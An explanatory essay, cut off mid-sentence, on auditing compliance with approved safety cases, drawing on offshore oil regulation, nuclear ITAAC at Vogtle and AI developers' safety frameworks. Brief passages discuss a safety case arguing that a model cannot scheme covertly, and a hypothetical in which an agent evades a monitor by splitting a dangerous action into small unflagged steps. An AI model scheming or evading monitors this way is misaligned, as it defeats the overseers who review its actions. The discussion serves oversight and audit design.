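# Checking Compliance with an Approved Safety Case Without Reopening the Risk Judgement

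## What an approved safety case settles

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The United Kingdom formally introduced the idea in its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Carmakers, healthcare organisations and the people responsible for high-rise buildings later adopted it, and since 2024 researchers and companies have tried to adapt it to the most capable AI models.

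Where a regulator or a customer requires a safety case, someone with authority has to approve it before the system goes into use. Inspectors and auditors who visit afterwards can certainly ask whether the company is keeping the commitments it made in the safety case. It is much less clear whether they can ask if those commitments were ever good enough. If they can, the approval gives the company little to rely on, but if they cannot, a mistake in the approval may stay in force for years.

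### The parts of a safety case

Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard on the safety of its systems, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Engineers and AI researchers both quote this definition, and the ministry's guide for project teams, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats it.

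A system can be safe and still carry some risk. The ministry wants evidence that the identified risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British practice means that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The case applies only to the stated application and environment, so a case for a machine in a workshop does not cover the same machine on the deck of a ship.

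An imagined air tank in a small workshop shows the parts. A compressor fills the tank, and a burst could kill someone standing nearby.

| Part | In the air tank's safety case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The tank is safe to run in this workshop at 8 bar |
| Risk limit | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a burst in any year |
| Controls | A switch that stops the compressor at 9 bar; a relief valve that opens at 10 bar |
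| Assumptions | The switch and the valve never fail from the same cause; nobody fits a more powerful compressor |
| Evidence | Maintenance records for the compressor; bench tests of the switch and the valve |

A multiplication joins these parts. According to the maintenance records, the compressor's regulator sticks, and so overfills the tank, about once in ten years. In the bench tests the switch failed one time in a hundred, and so did the valve. The chance of a burst in any year is therefore

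0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times better than the limit. But the sum works only if the switch and the valve fail independently. If oil from the compressor can foul both at once, one factor of 0.01 drops out, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and the tank is ten times over the limit.

The case relies on the assumption of independence and does not itself prove it. The ministry expects a safety case to contain several assumptions, particularly early in a project. It wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to review and agree them early, and suggests circulating them in a separate list well before the safety case report is ready.

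### What approval adds

The tank's safety case is only its owner's opinion until an official approves it. By approving it, the official accepts that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is low enough for the people who work beside the tank, and that the switch and the valve keep the risk below that limit if they work as described and the assumptions are true. Whether the controls keep the risk within the limit is an engineering question. The limit itself is a judgement about how much danger other people should bear, and engineering skill gives no one special standing to settle it.

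The ministry's guidance defines three kinds of signature on a safety case report. Someone who "agrees" a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. Someone who "endorses" it confirms that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. Someone who "authorises" it accepts responsibility, and if that person is the project's own safety delegate, they accept the project's safety risks. If a risk is still "unacceptable" after every practicable measure has been taken, the decision goes up to two-star rank. A written agreement must then define the circumstances in which people may be exposed to the risk and explain why, for example because of military necessity.

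These people sign a report. The ministry holds that nobody can approve the body of evidence itself, only a summary of it at a particular time, so an approval covers the system as it was then, even though the system will go on changing. The approval may also come with caveats, such as temporary limits on use, and the official who accepts them has to consider how to enforce them. The project remains responsible for safety after approval, although following a regulator's requirements is evidence of good practice.

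According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer typically prepares its own safety case before a major decision, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could use one to explain how they have followed their own risk management policies. No outside authority has to approve a safety case used this way.

### Whether the controls hold, and whether they would be enough

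The reasoning in any safety case has the same short form. Let H be the statement "the controls work as described and the assumptions are true", R the risk and L the limit.

1. H.
2. If H, then R ≤ L.
3. Therefore R ≤ L.

The argument supports its conclusion only if both lines are true. Approval settles L and the second line. The first line is a claim about the state of the world, so it can become false at any time after approval. In a compliance check, an auditor therefore tests H and takes the rest as given.

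In the workshop, H and the approved argument can fail separately. If a mechanic removes the relief valve for repair and forgets to put it back, H is false, and an auditor who looks at the tank will find that out. Suppose instead that the switch, the valve and the compressor are all as the owner described them, but damp air has been rusting the steel from inside. The approved argument assumed that only excess pressure could burst the tank, but a tank with a thin enough wall can burst at its ordinary 8 bar. The auditor would find every item on the list in order even if the tank were about to burst.

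A failed check shows that the argument no longer supports the claim as written, but it does not prove danger. If new tests show that the valve fails one time in fifty, the approved figure is wrong, but the chance of a burst is still 1 in 50,000 a year, which is inside the limit. Someone then has to work out how much the failed check matters.

Under the ministry's list of minimum evidence, a safety case should show that the safety requirements have been met, or that something adequately makes up for a failure to meet them. It should also show that the set of requirements is valid, meaning that it comes from thorough analysis and matches the system as designed and built.

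A safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute about whether controls would be enough. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a grasp of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. Tests on proxy tasks were meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on at least one of these. An auditor checking compliance could rerun those tests and confirm the scores.

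*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the premise that severe harm takes great stealth, citing two incidents that involved no covert skill. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad code release sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone had access to a privileged system and the ordinary controls failed.

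If the reviewers are right, a model could fail every stealth test and still be able to do severe harm. DeepMind's paper had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which for money was a loss above $1 billion. Of their two examples, CrowdStrike exceeds that threshold but Knight Capital does not. A defender of the safety case could also reply that both events were accidents, and that one mistake getting past oversight does not show that a saboteur could rely on doing the same. This dispute is about the second line, so rerunning the tests would not settle it.

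### Compliance check, merits review and judicial review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, draw the same distinction for the documents in which AI companies set out how they will limit catastrophic risks. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether the company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. The word "audit" can cover either kind of review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, uses it for both verifying developers' safety claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards.

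Merits review is administrative law's older name for a full second look at a decision. The Administrative Review Council, a body that advised Australia's Attorney-General, defined it in *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999). Someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy, and determines the "correct and preferable" decision. A decision is "correct" if it is lawful and "preferable" if it is the best of the lawful options on the facts. The reviewer takes the official's place and affirms or varies the decision.

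Judicial review is narrower. According to *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guide for the public in England and Wales, a judge examines whether a public body reached its decision lawfully, and does not substitute their own view of the right decision. The body may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

Suppose the workshop's neighbours object to the tank. A merits reviewer could tighten the limit to 1 in 100,000, require measurements of the steel, or refuse approval. A judge would ask whether the official had the power to approve the tank and followed the proper procedure. If the judge overturned the approval, the official might approve the tank again on the same terms. Both the reviewer and the judge would be examining the official's decision, whereas an auditor checking compliance would leave that decision alone and test the valve at the workshop.

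These boundaries are less clear in practice. In *Merits Review and Judicial Review*, the legal scholar Cane argues that the two kinds of review differ less than lawyers usually claim, and suggests that merits review is plausibly judicial review in disguise. Merits review can also be so narrow that it resembles a compliance check. Where a statute requires an official to act once certain facts occur, and the parties dispute those facts, the Administrative Review Council would limit the reviewer to deciding whether they occurred.

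The UK's *National Audit Act 1983* contains a limit of this kind. Section 6(1) lets the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which a department has used its resources. Under section 6(2), this does not entitle the auditor "to question the merits of the policy objectives" of the department. Section 7(2) applies the same limit to certain bodies that get more than half their income from public funds. For a government department, "policy" includes any government policy that relates to its functions, so the limit also protects objectives the department carries out for others.

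The National Audit Office says in *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016) that the bar is vital to its independence and objectivity because it keeps the auditor free from political influence. The office still examines how departments formulate policy. Its power to examine effectiveness also goes further than a compliance check, since an auditor can report that a programme missed its objective even though the staff followed every rule. In the air tank example, a rule like section 6 would stop the auditor from disputing the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it would not obviously stop the auditor from asking whether the switch and the valve achieve it. The Act protects the objective but leaves the means open to question, which is less protection than an approved safety case gets when auditors may check only compliance.

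### The case for separation, and the case against it

The owner of the tank bought that switch and that valve because an official had accepted them. If every inspector could reconsider and reject them, nobody could sensibly invest on the basis of an approval. For a related reason, the Ministry of Defence wants projects to find out that a system is not safe enough before they have spent too much on it, and wants regulators to indicate early whether an approach is likely to be approved. Early answers are of little use to a project unless they last. Legal rules of finality protect some of this reliance on approvals, because under them a completed decision stands unless someone uses a recognised route to change it.

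The effort of repeating an assessment is another reason not to reopen it. The Administrative Review Council accepted that merits review may be inappropriate where a decision came out of a process that would be slow and expensive to repeat, such as a public inquiry with many participants. It gave the example of listing heritage sites after public hearings. Reopening a safety argument takes a lot of work even without hearings. The outside review of DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months, for one published argument and with little help from the company. Few inspectorates could do that on every visit.

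Expertise is a weaker reason than it looks. The Council rejected it as a ground for excluding merits review, reasoning that experts' findings also need checking and that a tribunal can appoint its own experts. A person who can read a valve's test log may still be unable to judge how steel fails, and *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on an earlier edition of the standard, treats the sufficiency of evidence as one of the subtlest questions in building a safety argument. But this difficulty supports having competent people judge sufficiency rather than having nobody judge it.

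Accountability seems to me a better reason not to reopen the risk judgement. An official signed off on the tank and can be held responsible for it. If an inspector may replace the 1 in 10,000 limit with their own figure, the owner faces two limits, and after an accident the official and the inspector can each blame the other.

When the approval is wrong, auditors who check only compliance go on enforcing the mistake, and their clean reports make the approval look sounder than it is. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review with inaccurate results can create a false sense of security. An accurate review can do the same if the safety case is bad. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a badly made safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. A compliance check on such a case adds another endorsement without testing the conclusion.

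How serious this is depends on whether anyone else is asking if the controls are enough. The Council started from the view that decisions affecting people's interests should be open to merits review, and that anyone who wants to exclude it must show that the benefits outweigh the loss. The ministry wants people to keep trying to refute the safety case throughout the system's life. If evidence emerges that undermines an argument it had accepted, the whole case comes into question, and the system may have to come out of service. An inspector who sees rust on the tank may therefore have no grounds for marking the owner non-compliant, but needs to be able to report the rust to someone with the power to reconsider the approval.

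## Turning an approval into requirements that can be checked

Before checking compliance with a safety case, someone has to work out what the approved argument obliges the operator to do and which facts would count as a failure. Under offshore oil and gas law, the operator does most of this work, because it writes the safety case and then has to keep to it. Under the newer of two American routes to a nuclear licence, the company proposes a list of tests and acceptance criteria, which the regulator approves before construction starts.

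### The duty to follow an accepted case

In Great Britain, regulation 28 of the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires the "duty holder" to make sure that everyone follows the "procedures and arrangements described in the current safety case" wherever these may affect people's health and safety or the environment. The duty holder is the operator of an installation that produces oil or gas, or the owner of one that does not, such as a drilling rig. A breach is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

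An inspector therefore holds the company to its own document. If the accepted case for a platform says that the crew test the fire pumps every week, and the log shows a gap of a month, the company has broken regulation 28, even if monthly tests would have been safe. The company has complied if the log shows weekly tests, even if the inspector would have preferred daily ones. The inspector can decide either case by comparing the log with the document, without estimating the chance of a fire.

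The inspector needs the current version of the safety case. UK regulations define this as the version that the competent authority has accepted, plus later revisions, some of which can take effect without acceptance. For oil and gas, the competent authority is the Health and Safety Executive and the Secretary of State acting jointly.

The law allows for an accepted case sometimes being wrong. A company on trial has a defence if it proves that following the procedure was not in the best interests of people's health and safety in the circumstances, and that it had too little time to revise the case. This defence does not mention the environment, although the duty covers it.

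Because the company writes the case, it has a reason to promise little or to promise vaguely. The authority can resist this when deciding whether to accept the case, but afterwards the inspector has to work with the accepted wording. Regulation 28 also covers procedures and arrangements rather than the condition of the steel, so a platform could corrode, like the air tank, while its operator kept to the case. Separate regulations from 1996 cover structural integrity. The offshore regime has extended to carbon storage and hydrogen production since 6 April 2026, according to *New 2026 CCUS and hydrogen rules for offshore* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Burness Paull.

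Australia's newest offshore rules, which took effect on 12 June 2025, have a similar aim. According to an explanatory statement from the Australian Government (2024), one of their objects is that companies should build, operate and modify offshore facilities "only in accordance with an accepted safety case".

Section 2.5 of the Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* requires the operator to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess its likelihood and consequences, and name the controls that would bring the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The safety case must then say which controls are critical to safety, provide for inspecting, testing and maintaining the equipment, and specify the performance standards that apply. An inspector can then trace a possible explosion to a gas detector, and the detector to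 the standard it has to meet.

British law has a comparable step and adds an independent verifier, who examines and tests the parts of an installation whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. The verifier must not examine anything they have been responsible for.

### Inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria

A regulator that licenses a nuclear plant before anyone builds it has to predict that the finished plant will match the licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a procedure for this since 1989, in Part 52 of its rules. Its combined licence settles the safety and environmental issues of construction and operation before construction begins. *Commissioner Svinicki's Comments on SECY-15-0010* (Svinicki, 2015) includes a draft of the NRC's hearing procedures, which describes how the agency later confirms the prediction.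 The licence lists inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), and the plant cannot operate until the NRC finds that it meets all the criteria.

Each item has three columns. The coolant and fuel-handling examples below come from Spencer (2019), *ITAAC Hearing Process*, a presentation by an NRC lawyer about the new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The last row puts the imagined air tank into the same form.

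| Design commitment | Inspections, tests, analyses | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The coolant system circulates water to remove heat from the core | Measure the flow with four pumps running at no-load pressure and temperature; calculate the flow with fuel in place and 10 per cent of steam generator tubes plugged | Calculated flow is at least 301,670 gallons per minute |
| The grippers that lift fuel cannot open while fuel hangs from them | Hang a dummy fuel assembly from the gripper and operate the "open" control | The gripper does not open |
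| The tank's relief valve limits the pressure | Raise the pressure on a test bench until the valve opens, ten times | The valve opens between 9.8 and 10.2 bar every time |

The required flow is about 19 cubic metres of water a second. This criterion is checkable because it specifies what to measure, under which conditions, and what counts as a pass. An engineer who thought nuclear power too dangerous and one who thought the NRC too cautious could both run the test and report the same result. The table does not include the level of acceptable risk. The official who approved the air tank used the limit of 1 in 10,000 to decide that a valve opening at 10 bar was good enough, but the inspector needs only a pressure gauge to check that the valve opens at that pressure.

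The coolant item still depends on some judgement, because the company measures the flow before it loads fuel, when the water meets less resistance, and has to calculate the flow after loading. Two engineers could agree on the measurement but disagree about the calculation, so the calculation method needs as much attention as the flow figure.

According to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*, completing the listed items must be necessary and sufficient for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence and the law require. The NRC judges the design itself when it approves the design and grants the licence.

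The list then works as follows:

1. The company carries out the inspections, tests and analyses and keeps the results at the site. NRC inspectors examine a sample of the items themselves.
2. For each completed item, the company sends the NRC a closure notice explaining why it believes the plant meets the criterion.
3. If a later event materially alters that explanation, the company sends another notice showing how it resolved the problem.
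4. At least 225 days before it plans to load fuel, the company sends notices explaining how it will complete every open item, including the specific procedures and methods of analysis.
5. When it has completed everything, the company sends a final notice. The NRC staff then decide whether the plant meets all the criteria, and they aim to do so within 17 days if everything else is in order. This is the finding under section 52.103(g) of the rules, and the company cannot load fuel without it.

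Until that finding, the staff's decisions on individual items are interim. Afterwards, under section 52.103(h), the items on the list stop being requirements, although the licence and the NRC's other rules still apply to the plant. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to follow its current safety case for as long as the installation operates.

Southern Nuclear Operating Company (Southern) received the licences for Vogtle Units 3 and 4 on 10 February 2012. Index numbers in the lists ran to 875 for Unit 3 and 881 for Unit 4, although licence amendments had removed or merged some items. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3; Hearing Opportunity* (2020) gave a planned fuel-loading date of 23 November 2020, but the NRC did not make its finding until 3 August 2022, more than 20 months later. For Unit 4, the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4; Hearing Opportunity* (2022)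 gave a planned fuel-loading date of 2 September 2022 and a deadline of 4 April 2022 for hearing requests.

### What a challenger has to show

Before the finding, members of the public can ask for a hearing, which the NRC calls a "very narrow opportunity" in *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors*. A challenger must apply within 60 days of the NRC's notice and show standing, meaning a personal interest that the plant's operation may affect. The challenger must also produce evidence that, unless disproved, would establish that the plant does not or will not meet at least one criterion, and that the failure would have specific consequences in operation that undermine reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public.

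If a challenger obtained a calculation putting Vogtle's coolant flow at 300,000 gallons per minute, they could show that the flow missed a criterion. But the shortfall is only about half of one per cent, and the challenger would still have to show that it endangered people.

A challenger who thinks 301,670 gallons is too low cannot raise that at the hearing, because the NRC approved the criterion when it issued the licence. Spencer listed the separate petitions available for such objections. Under section 52.103(f), anyone can ask the NRC to modify the licence on a matter of operational safety. The commissioners decide the request after hearing from their staff, and the NRC must consider whether it needs to act before the activity concerned begins. Under section 2.206, a petitioner can ask the NRC to suspend or revoke the licence, or to change it on matters such as construction. Under section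 2.802, a petitioner can ask the NRC to change a rule, and so can challenge a reactor design that the NRC has certified by rule, as it had Vogtle's.

The procedures are fast because the plant is nearly ready. The NRC aims to finish within 210 days, and the Atomic Energy Act requires a decision by the planned fuel-loading date "to the maximum possible extent". If a hearing runs late, the plant can still start, provided the staff find that all the criteria are met and the commissioners find that the public will have adequate protection in the meantime.

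### The challenge to Vogtle Unit 3

Only one group, Nuclear Watch South, tried to use this hearing at either unit. It had no lawyer. On 20 April 2020 it petitioned about two items that were still open on the Unit 3 list. Item 760 covered the reactor's main structures, including their concrete walls, and item 761 covered the shield building. The group argued that Southern's notices for these items were "grossly incomplete" and lacked the detail the NRC needed to find that the plant met, or would meet, the criteria. It alleged problems in placing the concrete and missing nondestructive testing, and claimed that Southern had laid off its last civil engineer in 2018.

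In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* of 15 June 2020, the commissioners refused the group a hearing. They were unsure whether the group was arguing that missing information had kept it from making its case or that the omissions were themselves its case, so they considered the petition both ways.

On the first reading, the group should have consulted Southern about the missing information before filing but had not. It also had not shown that the rules required the information or how the information would have helped it. On the second reading, it had not identified a faulty procedure or method of analysis, or any specific consequence for the plant's operation. Southern's notices followed an industry template that the NRC staff had endorsed, and the company could keep its test reports at the site for inspectors instead of submitting them. The group's expert had signed a declaration supporting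 the petition but had not explained his reasons. He had started work at Vogtle only in October 2016, after some of the events in dispute. The group also had not addressed standing.

The commissioners answered the complaint about nondestructive testing differently. To the extent that it challenged the methods specified in the list, they treated it as a challenge to the approved criteria themselves. The NRC had already reviewed how Southern would inspect these structures, and the matter was "resolved with finality".

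That was the order's clearest use of the line between compliance and merits. Most of the other reasons for refusing the group a hearing concerned how it had put its case. The commissioners did not have to decide whether the walls were sound, so the refusal is weak evidence about the state of the concrete. They also declined to consider shortcomings in the staff's review, after the staff admitted leaving several documents out of a status report. In the presentation *ITAAC Hearing Process Lessons Learned*, Blanton, a lawyer for Southern, praised the procedures but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the part that governs a full hearing.

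### Where the method breaks

Some criteria are worded so vaguely that the inspector has to make the risk judgement again. The Australian regulations require the operator's safety management system to provide for "adequate communications" between the facility and relevant vessels, aircraft and shore bases. An inspector who finds one working radio on a platform has to decide whether one is enough, which means deciding how much risk the crew should bear in an emergency. The operator can avoid this by writing a performance standard into the safety case, such as two radio links on separate power supplies, which the regulator can accept or refuse. The law can hardly set such a figure, since it covers both crewed platforms and pipelines. AI developers' frameworks have the same wording problem. The American scheme has a vague term in its hearing rule, where a challenger who has proved that a criterion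 was missed must still argue about "adequate protection".

Other requirements limit events that are too rare to test for directly. If the air tank's true burst rate were exactly at its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of seeing no burst in n years would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only after about 30,000 years. The inspector can't watch one tank for that long, or 30,000 identical tanks for a year, so they test the switch and the valve and rely on the approved argument for the rest. Testing the two parts separately would not reveal that oil could foul both at once.

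Safety culture is even harder to check. The UK offshore regulations require a company's accident prevention policy to include measures to build "a strong safety culture with a high likelihood of continuous safe operation". They also list practices that should help, such as rewarding people who report near misses, working with elected safety representatives and protecting whistleblowers. An inspector can check that a reporting scheme exists and count the reports, but a low count might mean either that little goes wrong or that the crew are afraid to report problems.

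The method is also harder to apply when a company builds something other than what the regulator approved. Item 819 on the Vogtle Unit 3 list required a gap of at least 3 inches between the reactor's main structures and the annex building, so that they would not collide in an earthquake. The minimum had been 4 inches until February 2018. After the walls were up, Southern found a bulge that narrowed the gap to 2 3/16 inches in one place.

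Instead of rebuilding the wall, the company asked the NRC on 7 February 2020 to relax the criterion for that area to 2 1/16 inches, an eighth of an inch less than the gap it had measured. According to an NRC licensing board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020) of 10 August, Southern argued that the 3 inches were meant to leave at least 1 inch during the most severe earthquake the design allows for. In its computer models, more than that remained at the bulge. The NRC staff granted the amendment on 4 August.

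On Southern's analysis, the change was reasonable. The 3-inch criterion stood in for a requirement of 1 inch, and demolishing a sound wall to meet it would not have made anyone safer. But a criterion fixed in advance is useful because the company cannot adjust it to fit the result, and here the new figure came after the wall was built. In such a case, the procedure for making the change protects the public. Southern needed both a licence amendment and an exemption from the certified design, and the NRC staff had to evaluate the safety of the change.

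Changing the criterion also let the public raise an objection that the ITAAC hearing would not have allowed. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group with members living near the plant, could challenge the amendment, though not the rest of the plant's licensing basis. It argued that the reactor building was sinking and that the criteria could not be met. Southern answered that its measurements suggested the walls would lean away from the annex. The board accepted that the League had standing but found neither of its two arguments admissible, and the League appealed to the commissioners (Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, 2020).

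### Whether the scheme shuts the public out

Opponents of a plant can fairly say that this scheme leaves them very little room to challenge it. The one hearing open to them as the plant nears completion excludes environmental issues and any argument that the criteria are too weak. They have to show a safety consequence from the company's summaries, while the full test reports may stay at the site. At Vogtle Unit 3, hearing requests were due by 13 April 2020, more than two years before the finding that the criteria were met, and 280 items were still open in January 2020. Challengers had to contest plans for tests that nobody had yet run, although the procedures allow later filings. Industry wrote five of the six comment letters on the draft procedures.

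The NRC's reply, as Spencer put it to the public in 2019, is that people could take part earlier, including in hearings, when the agency resolved the design, the site, the environmental effects and most other matters before issuing the licence. ITAAC cover only what nobody could check until the company had built the plant. Reopening everything at the late hearing would leave the earlier hearings with no lasting effect.

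That reply is convincing for objections that people could have raised before February 2012. It is weaker for a defect in the approved design that was found during the next ten years of construction, or for someone who moved to the area in 2015. Unless the defect caused the plant to miss a criterion, the only option left to objectors was to petition the NRC to change its own decision.

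## How an auditor gathers evidence and reports a finding

Inspectors at Vogtle worked from a list of tests and pass marks that the NRC had approved years earlier. Auditors of AI developers usually start from a policy that the developer wrote in ordinary prose, and have to work out what would count as a breach. They still follow the same steps as other compliance auditors, who settle which text applies, decide what evidence would show a breach, get access, sample the records, run tests, hear the developer's response, grade the result and report it.

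In a hypothetical example, a developer's AI agents write and run code on the company's own computers. A monitoring program flags suspicious actions for staff to review. The approved safety case requires staff to review at least 95 per cent of flagged actions within an hour.

### Fixing the requirement

The auditor needs the version of the requirement that applied when the events took place, and AI developers rewrite their frameworks often. Six versions of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applied at some point between January and July 2026. An auditor would have to judge a decision made in March against version 3.0 and one made in June against version 3.3. The choice of version can change the result. Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and it has since dropped that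 unconditional promise. Anthropic publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes, so an auditor can reconstruct what applied when.

The auditor then has to define the terms. The hour could start when the monitor raises the flag or when the alert reaches someone's screen. A review could mean opening the alert or reaching a decision about it. The auditor should write down the definitions before seeing any data, so that neither side can pick the one that gives the result it wants. The auditor should also report any wording whose meaning remains unclear. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as some scientists do before an experiment.

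Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for an auditor to assess compliance with a whole framework. The auditor can grade each commitment as the company worded it, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. The auditor can check a list of controls, which are specific steps that the company either took or did not take. Or the auditor can rate each process on a maturity scale. They think a maturity scale probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels of performance when only one of them counts as compliance.

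Their example of a control list is meant to keep a safety case accurate after the model's release. The five controls are two named staff who monitor the safety case, a protocol for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of the threats, and a meeting after each release. A company could have all five in place and still have an outdated safety case if nobody at the meetings noticed a change that mattered. Under this proposal, the company may also write the list, which would give it a lot of influence over the result.

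For each flagged action, the evidence for the one-hour requirement is the time the monitor flagged it and the time a member of staff decided what to do about it.

### Obtaining access

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into four tiers. For the imagined developer, structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show that the company has a review team. Procedural sources, such as internal instructions, would show that managers told the team to act within an hour. Operational sources, such as interviews and visits during a shift, would show how the team works on an ordinary day. Only technical sources, here the system's logs, would show how long each review took.

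Developers have good reasons to withhold logs, which can contain trade secrets and personal data. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files reviewers open, limiting each reviewer to the material they need, and having them work in a supervised room. In interviews, staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the product's release, so reviewers need to interview them privately and make a credible promise of anonymity.

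If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the refusal against the company, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. This gives developers a reason to cooperate. But a refusal doesn't show how long any review took, so auditors should disclose when a report relies on one.

### Drawing a sample

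Suppose the developer's log for the first half of 2026 lists 8,000 flagged actions. A computer could compare all the timestamps in seconds. It would have more trouble determining whether a reviewer examined an action or dismissed it unread, so the auditor reads a random sample of the records.

The sample has to be large enough that a developer who was breaking the requirement would be unlikely to pass by luck. If staff reviewed exactly 95 per cent of actions on time, the chance that all n actions in a random sample were on time would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 actions and 0.048 for 59. A random sample of 59 with no late reviews therefore supports the requirement at 95 per cent confidence, because a developer who reviewed less than 95 per cent of actions on time would produce such a sample less than one time in twenty.

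If the auditor is willing to accept one late review, the chance of passing by luck has an extra term, for samples with exactly one failure. With 93 actions it is

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² = 0.04998,

which is just under 0.05.

| Requirement | Late reviews allowed in the sample | Smallest sample at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% within an hour | 0 | 59 |
| 95% within an hour | 1 | 93 |
| 99% within an hour | 0 | 299 |

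The auditor has to choose a row before starting. An auditor who draws 59 actions, finds one late review and then extends the sample to 93 gives the developer two chances to pass. This raises the probability of passing to about 7.5 per cent for a developer whose true compliance rate is exactly 95 per cent. To keep that probability under 5 per cent after the first failure, the auditor would need another 90 actions with no late reviews, for a total of 149.

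Good developers are also more likely to fail the test when the sample is small. A developer that reviews 99 per cent of actions on time has only a 55 per cent chance of passing 59 draws with no failures. If the auditor had planned 93 draws with one failure allowed, the same developer would pass 76 per cent of the time.

One late review in 59 does not prove a breach either, because a developer who only just met the requirement would have about three. The auditor needs at least seven late reviews in 59 to conclude, at the same 95 per cent confidence, that there was a breach. If there are one to six, the auditor has to draw a larger sample or report that the evidence is inconclusive.

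The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, so that finding one late review does not change the chance that the next one is late. That is very nearly true if the auditor draws at random from the whole period and the list is much longer than the sample, but not if the auditor takes 59 consecutive actions from a Tuesday. If nobody works on Sundays and every Sunday alert waits until Monday, roughly one review in seven is late and the developer is well outside the requirement, but every Tuesday sample could still contain no late reviews.

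The list must also be complete, because the sample cannot include an action that someone deleted from the log or that the monitor never flagged.

### Testing, and testing by other methods

So far the auditor has relied on the developer's own records. To get independent evidence, the auditor could plant harmless actions that the monitor should flag, including some overnight, and measure how long the response takes. Homewood and colleagues list such exercises on live systems among their technical sources of evidence.

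The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose in its report on third-party testing. Some confirm the developer's own work by repeating or examining it. Others use different methods to test how robust the developer's conclusions are. The Forum also describes outside experts who add skills or capacity to the developer's team rather than check its claims.

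The right-hand column below applies the distinction between a compliance check and a review of whether the approved argument is good enough. It does not come from the Forum's report, which left out regulatory compliance assessments.

| Assessment | What the assessor does | Is it a compliance check? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring | Yes: it checks that a reported result is true |
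| Methodology review | Asks whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure | No: it questions a test that the approval accepted |
| Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from the evidence to the safety conclusion | No: it re-examines the argument |
| Open-ended assessment | Tests the model by methods the assessor chose | Only if the approved text requires outside testing |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to get around the safeguards | Only if the approved text sets a pass mark for resisting attack |

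Replicating a developer's results is difficult. The Forum notes that assessors need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, and that models do not give the same answers every time. A developer could therefore honestly report a score just under a danger threshold, and a rerun could come out just over it. The auditor can call this a breach only if the requirement specifies how many runs to make and how to combine them. The Forum suggests concentrating replication on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

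Suppose outside testers, using their own methods, discover that an agent can split a dangerous action into small steps that the monitor does not flag. The developer may still have reviewed every flagged action within the hour. Like the rust on the air tank, the discovery is not a breach, but whoever can reconsider the approval needs to be told about it.

### Hearing the developer and grading the result

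The auditor should show the developer a draft before finishing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends set times for the developer to correct factual errors, supply evidence that the auditor overlooked and respond to provisional conclusions. The final record should include the developer's objections and the auditor's answers.

A hearing can change the result. Suppose the auditor finds seven late reviews in 59, which is enough to show a breach, but the developer proves that a clock fault added an hour to two of them. That leaves five late reviews, which is too few. The auditor should then check whether the fault also made any late reviews look on time, since the developer has little reason to raise that.

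A company can miss a requirement without being at fault. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0612 Appendix B* (2026), which took effect on 18 May 2026, gives inspectors a two-part test for what the agency calls a performance deficiency. Inspectors ask:

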